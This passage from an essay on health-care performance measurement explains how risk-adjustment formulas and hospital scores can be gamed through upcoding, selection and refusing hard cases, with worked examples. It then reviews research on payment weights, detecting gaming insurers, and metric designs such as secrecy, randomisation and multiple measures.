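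The proof assumes that a hospital can treat everyone. If K has a waiting list, its score improves most when it treats the moderate cases first, although the severe ones would gain three times as much. This is because moderate cases are 20% of K's patients but 50% of the standard mix, so each counts 2.5 times, while each severe case counts 0.625 times. A moderate case therefore earns K 37.5 points and a severe one 28.1. At J, each of the ten severe patients counts five times, so one more death among them lowers J's score by five points, more than the gap between the hospitals.

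The denominator, meaning every patient who could have been treated, is also hard to establish. England's bowel cancer audit lists everyone diagnosed, but nobody keeps such a list for an individual heart surgeon, and it isn't obvious whose list should include a patient whom three surgeons have refused to operate on.

### Weights chosen for incentives

Health economists faced a similar choice over how to pay insurers. An ordinary formula pays the average cost of people with the same recorded features. Glazer and McGuire (2000), in *Optimal risk adjustment of health insurance premiums*, argue that the formula's weights should give insurers the right incentives, even if those weights predict cost less well. They start from the idea, set out in the reprint *Optimal Risk Adjustment in Markets with Adverse Selection* (2017), that a government can improve a market by taxing bad contracts and subsidising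 good ones. A health insurance regulator can't easily do this directly, because it can't check every detail of the care that a plan offers, but it can do it through the payment formula.

Suppose 100 chronically ill people cost $10,000 a year each and 100 healthy people cost $2,000 each. The records are an imperfect guide to who is ill.

| | Condition on record | Nothing on record |
|---|---|---|
| Chronically ill people | 90 | 10 |
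| Healthy people | 10 | 90 |
| Average cost, which an ordinary formula pays | $9,200 | $2,800 |
| Payment chosen for incentives | $11,000 | $1,000 |

Under the ordinary formula, an insurer receives an average of $8,560 for a chronically ill person, which is $1,440 less than the cost of care, and $1,440 more than the cost of care for a healthy person. The insurer can therefore gain by offering poor care for chronic illness, so that ill people go elsewhere. Payments of $11,000 and $1,000 remove this incentive because they average $10,000 for an ill person and $2,000 for a healthy one, matching the cost of care. The government spends the same total. The new payments are about 1.56 times as far from the overall average of $6,000 as the old ones, a linear change of the kind that Glazer and McGuire identified.

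The incentive payments predict individual costs less well than the ordinary formula, explaining 44% of the variation in this example compared with 64%. A government that judged formulas by prediction alone would therefore reject the incentive payments, even though they are better overall. Chan (2026), in the theoretical paper *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals*, also finds that a formula that predicts very well can leave people worse off.

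But the incentive payments give insurers more reason to upcode, because adding the condition to a member's record is now worth $10,000 a year instead of $6,400. The profit on a healthy person with the condition on record also rises, from $7,200 to $9,000. The formula works if insurers can attract ill or healthy people only through the care they offer, but it backfires if they can find the people within a category who are cheap to insure, as Medicare Advantage plans seem to do.

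Credit for hard cases also weakens the reward for preventing them. Suppose an insurer could spend $500 to prevent an illness that would cost $3,000 next year. Under a flat payment, it would save $2,500. If the formula pays $3,000 more for someone with the illness, the insurer loses that payment by preventing it and ends up $500 worse off. Eggleston, Ellis and Lu (2009), in *Risk Adjustment, Innovation and Prevention*, call this a "prevention penalty" and say that its size is unclear. Chan also concludes that recalculating scores every year can act as a tax on prevention, and proposes that payments reflect the profit or loss on a member over their whole time with the plan.

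### Lower weights on diagnoses that are easy to inflate

The government could pay less for diagnoses that insurers can inflate more easily than others. Medicare usually removes them from the payment formula instead, as it did with angina. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, argue that removing a diagnosis only because it is easy to manipulate is generally a mistake.

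In their model, the government publishes a formula, and insurers then inflate each diagnosis until further inflation costs more than it brings in. A version with one diagnosis is enough to show the trade-off. Let w be the share of the diagnosis's true cost that the formula pays, and let k be how easy the diagnosis is to inflate. Insurers inflate it by kw, and the government pays w for each unit, so it overpays by kw². Paying less than the true cost is also an error. The total squared error is

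error = (1 − w)² + k²w⁴

| | Full weight (w = 1) | Diagnosis removed (w = 0) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly hard to inflate (k = 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.14, at w = 0.77 |
| Very easy to inflate (k = 2) | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.46, at w = 0.42 |

Removing the very easy diagnosis is better than paying for it in full, which explains why Medicare removes it. But paying 42% of its cost cuts the error left after removal by more than half.

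Real formulas have many diagnoses, and Kaur and colleagues assume that the government can shrink their weights only through a single shared setting, as in ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients. This works well if the diagnoses are about equally easy to inflate, but badly if a few are much easier to inflate than the rest. A government can keep a group of easily inflated diagnoses if they predict cost well and are about equally easy to inflate. Removing a diagnosis makes more sense when a feature that is harder to fake carries much of the same information. Audits of the most easily inflated diagnoses could also make them harder to inflate, so that the government could keep them.

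Kaur and colleagues tested their method on Medicare's payment model, using upcoding simulated to match patterns in Medicare Advantage. The method made the formula much more robust to gaming and kept much of its accuracy, but these gains depend on real insurers behaving like the simulated ones. If every insurer upcoded equally, the government could subtract the same amount from each payment, much like Medicare's uniform cut, and keep the formula's full weights.

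Kaur and colleagues measure success by how accurate payments are after gaming, which leaves out selection. An insurer that receives 42% of the cost of an illness has a strong reason to avoid people who have it. Glazer and McGuire's argument supports raising the weight on a recorded illness above its average cost, and Kaur and colleagues' supports lowering it, so a government that faces both selection and upcoding has to decide for each illness which does more harm.

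### Finding out who is gaming

A regulator could keep the formula and audit the organisations that game it most. High scores alone are a poor guide to which organisations those are. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, give the example of one insurer with a true diagnosis rate of 5% that reports 10%, and another with a true rate of 12% that reports about 14%. The second reports more illness but inflates its figures less.

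Chang and colleagues assume that every insurer faces the same payments and that each has its own reluctance to game. They prove that nobody can work out an insurer's reluctance from its reported rate, because the true rate is unknown. But an auditor can still rank insurers by estimating what each would have reported for the same people. In one example, an insurer would report a rate of 17% for members whom a second insurer reports at 14%, so the first insurer is the one to audit. The method needs records of every feature that affects both a person's choice of insurer and their true health.

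In simulations with 20 organisations, an auditor checked the seven that looked most suspicious. The auditor found 86% of the five worst offenders using one version of this method, and 52% using a standard search for unusual records. When the organisations' members differed most, ranking organisations by payout alone was worse than choosing at random. When all the organisations served similar people, the method did no better than the standard search.

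The evidence from real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues ranked American states by how readily providers in traditional Medicare diagnosed diabetes, using records of 37,893 people, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with the presence of for-profit providers, which many researchers suspect of upcoding more. But the strongest of the five was only 0.29, and it alone was significant at the 5% level. With 104 statistics, chance alone would produce two or three positive correlations that strong. The ranking also treats any difference between states as gaming, including better detection of real diabetes.

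A follow-up paper, *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tries to separate false records from real illness. Its method is based on the idea that a real disease raises a person's risk of dying and a false record of it does not. Suppose a disease raises the risk of dying within a year by 20 percentage points in traditional Medicare, but an insurer's members who have it on record are only 15 points more likely to die than similar members who don't. The simplest explanation is that a quarter of the insurer's records of the disease are false.

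Among people who had just moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the estimated share of false records was close to zero for two conditions that didn't affect payment, as it should be. It was well above zero for two conditions that did, including malnutrition. When five insurers were examined separately for one of the paid conditions, two had rates that chance would not easily explain.

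The check on unpaid conditions is useful, but it doesn't rule out honest early diagnosis. An insurer that screens its members will find milder cases, which are less deadly, and the method will count some of them as false. The researchers assume that a disease is equally deadly in both groups after adjusting for age, earlier illnesses and similar factors. These methods are also hard to test against the truth. No Medicare records mark which diagnoses were upcoded, so *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026) uses simulated patients for another method of measuring upcoding. For now, the methods are more useful for deciding whom to audit than whom to punish.

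### Secrecy, chance and rules fixed afterwards

Designers can also make gaming harder by how they choose and use a measure. Manheim (2023) reviews the main options and their drawbacks in *Building less-flawed metrics*. He doesn't test them, and several look weaker when applied to the systems that adjust for difficulty.

People can't easily game a measure they don't know. Exams work this way, because students know the subject but not the questions. But people learn about the measure as they see who receives rewards, so secrecy is most useful when the designer uses a measure once and then replaces it. It would work badly for Medicare, because insurers could compare their payments with their members' diagnoses and soon work out the weights. Secrecy also reduces trust, and an allowance that surgeons can't inspect is unlikely to persuade them to accept a dangerous case.

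A designer can instead announce many possible measures and choose at random which will count. Suppose an insurer spends $300 to add a false diagnosis that pays $1,000. If each diagnosis has a one in four chance of counting, the false one brings in $250 on average, less than it costs to add. But the insurer also loses, on average, three quarters of the money for members who are really ill. Raising the payment to $4,000 would correct that, and would also make the false diagnosis worth $1,000 on average again. Random audits deter gaming better because only insurers with false records lose money.

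Using several measures makes it harder to improve a score by neglecting what it leaves out. England's bowel surgeons published the share of patients operated on alongside death rates, so a surgeon who refused patients to lower the death rate would also lower the share operated on. Manheim warns that extra measures add nothing if people can exploit them all in the same way. For instance, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop cheating. England's two hospital death ratios have this weakness because both depend on the diagnoses that hospitals record.

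The designer can also set the rules after everyone has acted. A regulator could wait until the end of the year and then ignore any diagnosis whose recorded frequency had jumped, as septicaemia did at Bolton. The threat alone might discourage upcoding. But hospitals that had honestly corrected poor records would lose their allowance too, everyone would learn the rules too late to respond, and whoever chose the rules could favour some hospitals. Manheim suggests giving the job to an uninvolved third party, who could only drop or reweight parts of a measure announced in advance.

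Manheim also recommends setting a standard to reach instead of a score to maximise, which removes the reward for gaming beyond the standard. People just below the standard still have a reason to game, and job training agencies near their targets had the most reason to keep jobless trainees' files open. If gaming does more harm than the incentive does good, he advises not using the measure at all. New York stopped using its measure for angioplasty patients in shock, and cardiologists treated more of them.
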